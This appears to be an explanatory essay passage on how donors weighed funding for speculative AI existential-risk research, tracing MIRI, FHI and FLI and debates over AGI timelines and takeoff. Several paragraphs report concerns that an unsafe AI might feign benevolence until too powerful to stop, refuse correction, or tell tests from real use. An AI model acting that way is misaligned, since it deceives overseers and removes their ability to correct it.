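# Criteria for funding speculative research on existential risk from advanced AI

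## Why do ordinary funding standards fit this research badly?

Since about 2000, a few small organisations have asked donors to fund research on how to keep future artificial intelligence (AI) from killing or permanently disempowering humanity. When the first of them started, the AI they worried about did not exist, and no comparable catastrophe had ever happened. Donors who took the request seriously needed a way to judge whether a grant would do more good than the same money spent on malaria or cancer. They drew on philosophy, forecasting and charity evaluation, and disagreed a good deal about the result.

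An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The harm must be permanent as well as severe. *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, excludes even a decade under a Nazi-style world regime, because humanity could eventually recover from it. Philosophers still dispute the exact boundary, and *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) compares definitions based on lost potential with those based on lost expected value.

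*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. Other writers define it differently. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) compare AI with a well-educated adult on ten kinds of mental ability, while researchers who survey experts often ask about machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts with different strategic implications, so a donor who hears that AGI is ten years away should ask which definition the speaker is using.

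An *intelligence explosion* is a hypothesized series of rapid, compounding gains in capability, set off by AI able to improve AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a dramatic acceleration of this kind as plausible by 2030, along with a slowdown or a continuation of current rates. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its designers or humanity intend. Early writers called the goal "Friendly AI".

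In probability theory, the *expected value* of a choice is the sum of its possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A 1-in-1,000 chance of saving 5,000 lives has an expected value of five lives, the same as saving five people for certain. The definition does not settle whether a donor should be indifferent between the two.

### What a funder can normally check

In August 2026 GiveWell, which researches charities and directs donors' money to the most cost-effective ones, announced a $276 million grant for insecticide-treated bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* explains GiveWell's reasoning, almost every step of which is based on measurement. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, about 11% of them in the DRC. A net cuts a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to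 56%, depending on location, for each year of effective protection, a range GiveWell drew from a systematic review of earlier studies. GiveWell estimated that 46 million of the 92 million nets would not reach anyone without the grant, and that the grant would avert about 67,000 deaths, at roughly $4,100 per death averted.

GiveWell staff then tested the estimate in the DRC, where provinces run their net campaigns at different times. They compared households that lived near each other on opposite sides of a province border, where only one side had recently received nets. Malaria infections and child deaths were lower after a campaign. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* explains that staff normally rely on academic evidence, especially randomised trials. This time they also commissioned interviews with households and community leaders, which confirmed the records of nets received.

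The answer is still inexact. GiveWell attributes 56% of the relevant deaths in the DRC to malaria, using a model based on little data, while a tissue-sampling study in Sierra Leone found malaria to be a cause in about 43%. But more tissue samples could narrow that gap.

An ordinary science grant offers weaker evidence of eventual benefit. A chemist who wants three years of funding for a new catalyst cannot promise that it will work or be used. But the funding agency can send the plan to catalyst experts for review. Within a few years, experiments will show whether the catalyst speeds up the reaction, and a rival laboratory can repeat them. The agency also spreads its money over hundreds of such projects, can review what earlier ones produced, and doesn't have to commit to a view of how the century will go.

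### What makes research speculative

Speculative research here means research whose value depends on contested premises about the future and which gets little corrective feedback in the meantime. It combines four difficulties.

The first reason is that there are no past cases to count. GiveWell starts with the number of people a problem kills. For human extinction that number is zero, which is consistent with either a negligible danger or a serious one that has not arrived yet.

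Speculative research also gives no early sign of whether it is succeeding. Malaria nets in the DRC wore out fast, and the share of infants sleeping under one fell from more than 80% just after a campaign to about 50% two years later. GiveWell responded by paying for more frequent campaigns in up to five provinces. A theorist working on how to align a machine that is decades away could be wrong the whole time and get no comparable signal. Research on existing AI models provides faster feedback, since an experimenter can see within weeks whether a technique changes a model's behaviour. But researchers can still only infer whether the technique would work on a far more capable system, and the tests have become harder to trust because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

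Some competent people also reject the premises of this research. Much of the concern about AI relies on the *instrumental convergence* thesis, the idea that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same means, power in particular. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this thesis, and that its leading defences, including mathematical theorems about power-seeking, fail to establish that version. A reviewer of the chemist's proposal would rarely have to settle such basic questions before scoring it.

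Finally, few people are in a position to judge this research. GiveWell's malaria team has 15 members, who together do more than 20,000 hours of research a year, and they can consult clinicians, statisticians and government officials who have no stake in the theory behind bed nets (GiveWell, 2026). The people who know the arguments about AI catastrophe best are mostly people already persuaded by them. Carlsmith (2021) acknowledges in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, that the friends and colleagues Carlsmith talks to most about the subject are "heavily selected for being concerned" about it.

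A reader commenting on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) objected that Friendly AI did not suit the organisation's standard methodology, and that just working out the right questions would be a large step forward. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, agreed. But he still saw a reason for the standard, because projects with some tangible result in the short or medium term are easier to hold to account and, in his view, more likely to succeed.

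Refusing every proposal that fails the usual tests also carries a risk. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench useless measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. A donor considering speculative research faces a smaller version of this dilemma and needs a way to reason about it before the data arrive.

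### The chain of conditions

One way is to break the value of a grant into the things that must all be true for it to matter. Let D stand for "the danger is real", meaning that without further work AI will cause an existential catastrophe. R stands for "research can reduce it", L for "work done now will still be relevant when the danger arrives", T for "this team can do that work", and N for "nobody else would have done it in time". The probability that the grant averts the catastrophe is then

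P(D) × P(R | D) × P(L | D, R) × P(T | D, R, L) × P(N | D, R, L, T)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each factor is a *conditional* probability, estimated by assuming that all the earlier links hold. The numbers in the following example are invented.

| Link | Invented probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is real | 10% | 10% |
| Research can reduce it | 10% | 1% |
| Work done now will still be relevant | 20% | 0.2% |
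| This team can do that work | 5% | 0.01% |
| Nobody else would have done it | 50% | 0.005% |

The result is 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. If we count only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the grant would save 400,000 lives in expectation, several times the figure for GiveWell's nets. Large stakes can make a grant look worthwhile even when its chance of success is very small. Philosophers call the extreme form of this problem Pascal's mugging.

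If a sceptic puts the team's chance at 0.5% instead of 5%, the product falls to 1 in 200,000 and the expected lives to 40,000. An admirer who says 50% gets 1 in 2,000 and four million lives. Because the links multiply, a tenfold cut to any other link would have the same effect. Increases are more limited because no probability can exceed 100%: the relevance link can rise at most fivefold and the last link can only double. Small disagreements also compound. A donor who halves all five numbers gets 1 in 640,000, while one who doubles them gets 1 in 625, about a thousand times higher, though neither has made an extreme estimate for any single link.

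Errors of this size do happen. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, used a 0.75% probability of AI catastrophe and attributed it to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters. A member of the group pointed out that its actual estimate was 25%. The figure was off by a factor of about 33, and in a product like this one, that makes the answer wrong by the same factor.

A single link may itself be a chain. Carlsmith's report in effect estimates D, with a deadline of 2070, by multiplying six probabilities. It gives a 65% chance that AI systems arrive that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works; 80% that there are strong incentives to build them; 40% that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive; 65% that some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage; 40% that this grows into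 the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone; and 95% that this outcome counts as an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the total to more than 10%. Low and high guesses for the premises gave a range of about 1% to about 40%, which in the invented example would put the final answer between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 5,000.

Carlsmith also warns about multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises. People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to make its conclusion look less likely. If seven nearly certain premises each get a cautious 90%, the product is 48%. People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they treat the later ones as more independent than they are.

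That second mistake is easy to make with the relevance link. In a proposal to model the cost-effectiveness of AI safety spending, the Global Priorities Project noted that the best work depends on when human-level AI arrives and how its builders design it. It favored direct safety work if human-level AI comes soon, and theory and capability building if it is distant. Suppose the 10% danger in the table splits evenly between early and late AGI, and today's work has a 40% chance of being relevant in the early case and none in the late one. L should then be 20%, but a donor who considers only the early case will enter 40% and double the grant's estimated value.

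The five links also leave out the chance that a grant causes the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. A commenter in the same 2010 discussion asked what would follow if a charity trying to prevent the end of life brought it about. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, included that possibility in a 2023 model that compares charitable projects by simulating many possible futures. In most simulated futures, a project against extinction changes nothing, because the catastrophe never comes or comes anyway; in some the project succeeds, and in others it backfires. When the model allowed for a long future, even the average over 150,000 simulations switched between positive and negative from one run to the next. In the invented example, a 1-in-50,000 chance of causing the catastrophe would cut the net benefit from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 33,000, and a 1-in-10,000 chance would make the grant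 harmful in expectation.

Research can also succeed in part. *The impact you might have working on AI safety*, a forum post, instead treats the dates when AGI arrives and when alignment is solved as uncertain, and estimates how much one person's work would raise the chance that the solution comes in time. This is closer to how research helps, but it still requires guesses about the organisation's role in the field and the person's contribution to the organisation, which are the same judgements that T and N require.

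Although crude, the product makes it easier to see where people disagree. Thorstad's objection concerns D. In 2010, Karnofsky accepted that AI had "enormous risks and upsides" and thought it a shame that many people laughed the subject off. But he did not consider the Singularity Institute, which worked on the problem, a strong opportunity for donors. He had heard many proposals for reducing existential risks directly and was not convinced that any would have a non-negligible effect, which is a doubt about R and T. He also complained that most arguments for giving to such causes would sound equally good for any proposal and any staff. Such an argument can raise D without changing the other four links.

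Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, discussed the relevance link in a conversation published by GiveWell (2011). He conceded that neuroscientists or AGI start-ups might discover something that made the institute's work moot, but argued that the work had a real chance of mattering, and that this chance was very important given the stakes. Tallinn compared the work to defusing a bomb, while Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worried that it might be wrong to think of the problem as a bomb at all.

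A critic can accept the first four links and still reject the last. Carlsmith expects markets, regulators and others to give AI developers strong incentives to avoid failures on the scale of a trillion dollars. If those incentives would lead a company to pay for the same research in time, a donor who funds it today achieves little beyond starting it earlier.

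## How did the first organisations justify themselves to donors?

The first organisation in this field offered its donors an earlier start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and MIRI now describes its original goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". By 2003 Yudkowsky had realised that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem and changed its appeals for money.

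### A race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky (2000) made the case for such an institute in *The Plan to Singularity*, published when he was 20. He named nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule, as the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and expected armies to turn it into weapons. His remedy was a *seed AI*, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can repeatedly redesign itself, using each gain in intelligence to make the next improvement. Once it passed human ability, which was the "Singularity" of the institute's name, it could prevent the catastrophe. He set 2010 as the target date but would have preferred 2005.

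Yudkowsky supported his case for urgency with estimates. The satirical forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* reproduces a 1999 message in which he gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival. His most realistic date for a self-improving AI was 2020, and he expected a nanotechnological war before 2015, so at the normal pace AI would come too late, but more money could bring it before the war. The same post quotes the institute's website from October 2000, which guessed that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, and warned that the date depended heavily on funding.

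On this view, a donor pays to shorten a dangerous period. If the yearly chance of extinction were a hypothetical 5%, an AI that arrived two years sooner would spare humanity an extinction risk of almost 10%. This calculation holds only if the AI itself is safe. On the same web page, the institute answered that its own design would be friendly to humanity, and that the institute would not exist if its founders thought otherwise.

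Yudkowsky decided against starting a company because it would take years to succeed, if it succeeded at all, and a venture capitalist would want to own the software. He wanted to publish the code, and thought that one paid programmer with a thousand volunteers would get more done than ten paid programmers with a closed product. A charity could also offer donors a tax deduction and apply to foundations, which rarely fund anything but charities.

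He estimated that the project needed about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years, enough for two programmers. About $10 million would pay for development teams and professional writers. With $100 million to $1 billion, he wrote, the institute "should definitely be able to make it to the Singularity". He said these figures were guesses and that even their order of magnitude was uncertain.

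Yudkowsky also argued in the plan that foundations would pay only for projects that fitted their charters, while rich individuals could let the institute spend the money wherever it mattered most. He expected little money from the general public, because even charities that court small donors typically get 80% of their money from a few large ones. He thought the best strategy was to find one person wealthy enough that the institute could stop worrying about funds.

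He did not want such donors to have much control. His "nightmare scenario" was a board of funders who lost their nerve when the AI was ready to run, or who insisted on safety rules that the AI's designers thought unworkable. To guard against this, he proposed contracts that would let the engineers leave with the code. A donor in 2000 would therefore have funded the AI but left its programmers to decide whether to switch it on.

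### The change of purpose

The Singularity Institute received charitable status in 2001. Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* carried the announcement, in which Yudkowsky said the institute's long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity". That January he had told a mailing list that he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) quoted a subscriber, Samantha Atkins, who had replied by asking where the plans for development, funding and staffing were.

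His views were already shifting. In June 2001 Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, treated benevolence as something that designers would have to build in, and analysed how an AI's psychology might differ from a human's. Over the next two years he gave up the idea that a superintelligence would follow human morality of its own accord, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology. The same chronology collects the purposes that the institute gave on its tax forms:

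| Years | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | Develop safe, self-modifying AGI and foster a community of researchers working on it |
| 2010–2012 | Develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, foster research on it, and otherwise improve humanity's odds of surviving new technology |
| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact" through research, public awareness and advice, and build it "as necessary" |

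The institute's thinking changed before its forms did. In the May 2004 issue of its bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, the new executive director, Tyler Emerson, announced a policy of starting no project that might pose an existential risk until someone had proved that the result would be good for all of humanity (Emerson 2004). He also asked for $10,000 in matching funds to give Yudkowsky a "subsistence salary" while he worked on the theory. But in the same issue the institute still told readers that accelerating AI was the way to accelerate the Singularity, and it invited programmers to join a team that then had two members.

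This change reversed what donors who feared extinction were supposed to fund. In 2000 they were supposed to help build AI as soon as possible, but in 2004 they were supposed to pay for theory and let the building wait. The stakes were equally high in both cases, so donors could not judge from the stakes alone which plan was right. Yudkowsky later called everything he had written up to 2002 "completely obsolete". In 2003 the institute cancelled Flare, the programming language it had begun as a first step toward the AI, after donations had paid for two years of work on a plan that Yudkowsky himself abandoned.

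### The argument in 2010

By 2010 the institute could state its case in a few pages. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) relied on a chain of qualitative claims. It gave no probability of disaster and no estimate of lives saved per dollar.

The first organisations began by arguing that humans dominate the planet because they were the first species clever enough to build a technological civilisation. Nothing suggests that humans are the cleverest species possible, and they may even be the "dumbest" that could have done it. The Singularity Institute had long opened its appeals with this idea. Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, copied an introduction from the institute's website, in which the institute predicted that humanity would be able to exceed the upper limit on intelligence within years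 or decades. An AI that exceeded this limit could also cure diseases and reduce the danger of nuclear war, so donors heard about an enormous benefit as well as a danger.

Yudkowsky and colleagues then argued that an intelligence explosion might be sudden. Every improvement makes an AI better at finding further improvements, but the easy improvements come first. Whether the gains grow or shrink depends on which effect is stronger. If each gain allows another 1.2 times as large, the gains compound, but if each allows another only half as large, they fade, and a first gain of 10 points adds up to 20 in total. The researchers admitted that the rate was hard to estimate but expected it to be high. They thought that AI was limited by software, so by the time someone wrote the right program there might be plenty of spare hardware to run many fast copies of it.

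The result would be a *fast takeoff*, a transition from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI too quick for people to correct mistakes. The case for funding research in advance depends heavily on this claim. If the transition took decades, companies and governments could study each new system and fix its faults as they appeared, and a donation in 2010 would add little.

A powerful AI would not be humane by default either. The authors dismissed robot rebellions as science fiction and described indifference as the real danger. Instrumental convergence implies that an AI with almost any goal would seek the energy and materials that people need to live. The authors added that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was too powerful to stop. If so, good behaviour in tests would prove little, and developers would need some other reason to believe the AI was safe.

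The authors argued that theory might make it possible to guarantee what an AI is trying to do, without guaranteeing that it will succeed. Nobody can prove that a chess program will beat a world champion, but an engineer can inspect the program and see that it searches for winning positions. The guarantee would have to survive perhaps a million changes that the AI made to its own code. They expected most goals to survive, because an AI would reject changes that conflicted with its current goals, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. An AI with a bad goal would refuse correction for the same reason, so they wanted the theory to be ready before the first such machine. They also doubted that anyone could write down human values as a list of rules, and suggested an AI that learned them by observing and questioning people.

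The paper answered two objections that a donor was likely to raise. The first was that the work was premature. The paper no longer gave a date for human-level AI. It said that nobody could be confident of its arrival within a few decades or rule it out, and that with so much at stake it was sensible to prepare for the earlier case. This claim is more careful than Yudkowsky's 2010 deadline and harder to refute. The second objection was that governments should simply restrict the technology. The paper replied that a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give whoever had it.

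The institute ended by saying that it was "too small to carry out all the needed research" and promising to seed four lines of work: the theory of stable goals, human brain emulation, models of how AI might develop, and better institutions for handling technological risk. It argued that early work deserved priority where its benefits would compound, for instance by attracting other researchers.

### Leverage

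Hardly anyone else was working on the problem, and the institute presented this as a reason to give. In the announcement *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, Emerson spoke of a "crucial window of opportunity" with "temporary but powerful leverage", and said that only a small group of scientists knew the central issues. In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, Bailey (2007) counted about 600 people at the Summit, the institute's annual conference.

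Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the Singularity Institute's largest donor, put the argument in an investor's terms. The institute's *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) quotes him as asking, "Where can a small amount make a big difference?" He praised the staff for working on a very small budget and called the institute "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy".

Funders now call the underlying idea *neglectedness*, which means how little money and effort a problem already receives. It matters because people usually do the most promising work first, so later money does less good. If every doubling of a field's budget adds the same amount to its chance of success, one more dollar does 200 times as much good in a field that spends $500,000 a year as in one that spends $100 million.

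That result depends on the assumption about doubling. If the problem needs a large team before any progress is possible, the first dollars achieve nothing unless others follow. Yudkowsky conceded something like this in 2000, when he wrote that two full-time programmers were unlikely to bring about the Singularity and that their work would mainly make a larger project possible. Early money would then have leverage only through the later money it attracted, so a donor would have to judge whether the institute could attract any. A field can also be small because the problem is intractable or because experts think it unimportant. Open Philanthropy, which later became a major funder of this work, found few organisations devoted to global catastrophic risks and admitted that it did not have a strong understanding of how more funding would reduce those risks.

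### Who paid

At first the sums were tiny. Emerson listed the gifts for March and April 2004: $7,000 from Edwin Evans, $1,200 from Mikko Rauhala, two single gifts of $200, and gifts of between $10 and $150 from five monthly donors. Evans and Rauhala gave about nine-tenths of the money, which made funding more concentrated than Yudkowsky had predicted. The institute still sought small donors, and *Major site upgrade at singinst.org* (Yudkowsky, 2002) announced a web page titled "Why Small Donations Matter". The institute also had a legal reason to seek them, since a public charity is expected under American tax law to draw part of its support from the public.

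The rich individual in the 2000 plan turned out to be Thiel. He matched $100,000 of other people's gifts in the winter of 2005–06 and joined the institute's advisory board. According to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, he supplied half of a $400,000 matching fund in 2007, and his foundation has given the institute more than $1.6 million in total. In its 2007 appeal, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007), the institute predicted a powerful AI "in the coming decades" and promised to confront both "the opportunity and the risk". Thiel did not mind that the cause looked odd. He argued in a speech to wealthy people in Silicon Valley that anything truly new "will be seen as weird", as reported in Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes*.

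By February 2011 the institute was spending about $500,000 a year. Karnofsky, who took notes for GiveWell, recorded an income of $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year. Thiel had given $250,000 of this, between a third and a half of the total. Four full-time employees earned between $36,000 and $80,000, with Yudkowsky paid the most, and a programme for visiting fellows cost about $15,000 a month. The Summit made a small profit. In 2009 the institute lost $118,803 to theft by two former employees, nearly a fifth of that year's gross receipts of $631,794.

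Matching drives brought in much of the rest. MIRI's *Announcing the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge* (2009) offered $100,000 in matching funds and "unusually good philanthropic returns", by which the institute meant better odds of a good future and lower odds of extinction. Anissimov (2010), writing on the institute's blog, told donors that they could earmark gifts for particular proposals, many of them for academic papers. The next drive ran from December 2010 to January 2011, with a $125,000 match from Evans and Jaan Tallinn. Anissimov's *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* was addressed to people interested in "optimal philanthropy", meaning the greatest expected benefit to humanity per dollar. Tallinn said that humanity had only one chance to get the transition to machine intelligence right, and that he had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took the challenge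 as seriously as MIRI did. In the summer of 2011 some twenty backers put up another $125,000.

Many who responded to Anissimov's appeal read LessWrong, the rationality forum Yudkowsky had started in 2009. They posted their donations in the comments under the appeal. One gave $2,700, the whole balance of a bank account, and another wrote a cheque for $13,200. When readers asked whether it was rational to empty an account, the first donor mentioned a secure job, other savings and a habit of planning for such gifts. Another commenter noted that anyone who gave the institute $10,000 must already think the money did much more good there than it would by saving a child's life in a poor country.

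These donors could be demanding too. When the institute listed a "wildly successful" rationality camp among its achievements in the summer of 2011, a reader asked, "If it actually were a failure, how would we know?" The only evidence the reader had seen was the institute's own claim and a few personal testimonials. Someone else complained that the deadline created an artificial sense of urgency, but donated.

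A match doubles the effect of a gift only if the sponsors would otherwise have kept their money or spent it on something worse. If Tallinn and Evans would have given $125,000 anyway, a $100 donation added only $100. Economists and charity evaluators use the term *counterfactual impact* for the difference between what happens with a gift and what would have happened without it.

The institute's need for extra money was also less clear than its appeals implied. In February 2011 its staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more funding, although they liked to keep a small surplus for conferences and promising recruits. A project to build a Friendly AI might cost several million dollars a year, but only once the theory and the team were ready. Thiel's first $250,000 could have made a large difference even if the next $250,000 made little.

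### Universities and a research field

Donors who doubted that a small charity could build a safe AI, or should try, could fund research instead. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), founded at the University of Oxford in 2005, studied all the large threats to humanity, including AI. Bostrom made the case for such work at the first Singularity Summit in 2006, and *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007) records what he told the philanthropists in the audience. He described an experiment in which people would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. He thought donors neglected existential risk because they were similarly insensitive to scale, and that even a tiny reduction in the risk was worth a lot.

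Bostrom said that "we don't really know" what donors should fund, and that plausible ideas for reducing risk would sometimes increase it. He therefore suggested funding research into methods and into particular risks, and building scientific and policy institutions. Donors had to accept much less to support this than to support the Singularity Institute. Someone who finds a fast takeoff unlikely, or who doubts that anyone can design a benevolent AI in advance, may still want to know how large the danger is. However, that knowledge reduces risk only if somebody acts on it.

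University affiliation also gave access to other sources of money. GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013) puts FHI's annual budget at $1.1 million, including Oxford's overhead charges, for the equivalent of 12 full-time staff. Most of it came from academic grants and the James Martin School, an Oxford research institution, with some private donations. These funders expected peer review and a university's supervision, and few of them would have paid an independent theorist's salary. Their grants often required FHI to move its work toward the funder's interests, and repeated applications used up researchers' time. Yudkowsky had predicted this difficulty with foundation money in 2000. Unrestricted private gifts were small by comparison but could pay for the research that FHI thought most important.

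The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was founded at the University of Cambridge in 2012. Its founders included the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, whose book *Our Final Century* had already warned the public about such risks. Despite its prestige, in September 2013 the centre had only a board and one employee, whom it shared with FHI, and was still applying for academic grants to hire full-time staff, according to GiveWell. Shulman, a research associate at FHI, knew of no major philanthropist who gave to this area mainly out of concern for future generations.

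In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an organisation run by volunteers, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, after which Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI invited academics to propose projects, rather than offering to do the research itself, and set aside about $6 million for the first round. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes this as the first competition meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. Nearly 300 teams and individuals applied. Open Philanthropy judged that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, so it added $1,186,000. FLI's reviewers chose 37 projects, with an average grant of a little under $200,000.

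This suited Open Philanthropy, which had a lot of money and thought it too early to predict which research directions would matter for advanced AI. It was pleased that the winning projects ranged from machines that learn human preferences to the economics of automation and the control of weapons. It also wanted the projects to leave talented academics willing to work on the subject again. A field of such researchers might be worth more than any of the 37 projects, though that would take years to show. Open Philanthropy did not expect to be able to judge with confidence how well the projects were succeeding.

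The competition created problems that a direct grant would have avoided. Musk's money had to be paid out evenly over three years, which made shorter projects awkward to fund until Open Philanthropy contributed. FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, possibly because the grants were now too small to justify the paperwork. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was one reason the winners included relatively little on deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. MIRI, whose founders had set out fifteen years earlier to build the first superintelligent system, competed with university departments and won a grant for a project on keeping the interests of such systems aligned with human values.

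## Were the founding premises too speculative?

Donors who funded this research before 2015 relied on four claims: AGI could arrive within decades; it would then pass quickly from human-level to far superhuman ability; it would be an agent, meaning a system that acts in the world to achieve goals; and theory written before it existed would help make it safe. Critics called all four speculative, but some have held up much better than others.

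### AGI within decades

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near", an attack on the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of superhuman AI by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks down their argument, which starts from the premise that superhuman AI would require software as well as faster computers. Scientists could produce that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch, but Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. They argued that brain science slows down as it advances because each level of understanding reveals a more complicated one beneath it, an effect they called the *complexity brake*. Duplicating a brain would require knowing how its parts behave, and AI research seemed to them far from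 its goal and no faster than before. In a passage reprinted in *Existential risk from AI*, they wrote that without a deep understanding of cognition, "we can’t create the software that could spark the singularity".

That last step was the weak one. Cannon (2011) replied the same month, in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. The philosopher David Chalmers gave another sceptic a similar answer in *The Singularity: A Reply*. He argued that machine learning and artificial evolution might reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one, so the builders would not need a complete psychology first. AI Impacts added that Allen's claims about the pace of research were impossible to assess, because he offered no measure of how far it had come or had to go.

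Events have supported Cannon and Chalmers. Developers made today's strongest models by training them on enormous amounts of data, and still cannot fully explain how they work. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, reported that giving a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult (Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*, December 2026). GeekRadar reported that in the same week an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology (*OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026).

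Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the most quoted objection in February 2015, in Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought the danger was hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away and did not know how to work on it productively. He argued that human-level AI would need very different algorithms, because translation systems had read far more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people did. He was still using the Mars comparison a year later (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

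LessWrong readers discussed the interview in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*. One described MIRI's position as the view that nobody knew when AGI would come, so nobody should be confident of having enough time. Another pointed out that several other things have to happen before Mars can be overpopulated. The comparison fails because the first settlers would reach Mars long before it was overpopulated, which would give plenty of notice. Whether AI would give similar notice depends on the speed of takeoff, which Ng did not discuss. He also denied that AI was on a path to sentience, but the institute's 2010 argument required only an AI that was capable and indifferent.

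Ng's timescale and Yudkowsky's original target of 2010 both now look badly wrong. Chalmers thought human-level AI before 2100 was somewhat more likely than not, but would have been surprised to see it within three decades (*The Singularity*, 2010). By October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had correctly answered 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to a day (Chandra and colleagues, *TheoPhysEval*, 2026). People can still argue about whether such a system is close to AGI, because definitions differ and physics calculations are only one kind of intellectual work. But "within decades" has become a cautious forecast, and a donor who rejected the whole case in 2011 on Allen's grounds would have done so for a bad reason.

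### A fast takeoff

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson spent several weeks in late 2008 arguing about takeoff on a blog they shared. The book that collects their debate opens with an investor's problem. Some companies make tools that other companies use to improve their own tools, and these relations can form a loop in which each tool helps improve the next and the last helps improve the first. Hanson imagined a firm called UberTool that claimed to have found an especially good loop and asked for money by promising to outgrow everyone else. He thought investors should be very sceptical. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had pursued a real version of this plan in the 1960s, using his team's inventions to make the team better at inventing. The work was brilliant and influential, but the team's progress did not outpace the rest of the world's.

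Hanson accepted that AI could speed up growth enormously, as farming and industry had each done before. But he argued that useful ideas come from many places and spread through trade and copying, and that intelligence depends mostly on a large stock of accumulated knowledge, which no single project could assemble. He therefore expected the whole economy to accelerate together. Yudkowsky answered that earlier growth was a poor guide because the brains doing the research had stayed the same throughout. He argued that fairly modest differences between human and chimpanzee brains had produced civilisation, and that an AI that could rewrite its own design might gain as much again in weeks or less, leaving every rival behind.

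The dispute affects which research is worth funding. If one project will suddenly dominate the world, almost everything depends on that project's design, so a theory of safe design is extremely valuable. If many systems advance together, competition, law and monitoring matter more. So far the industry looks more like Hanson's picture. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, the best open Chinese models are some months behind, and all of them learned from a vast amount of human writing. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about generality, since a single training method has produced systems that write software, prove theorems and decode old ciphers.

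Chalmers gave the argument for an intelligence explosion in a more exact form. Call human-level artificial intelligence AI, a system more intelligent than any human AI+, and a system as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse AI++. The argument has three premises:

1. Somebody will eventually build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
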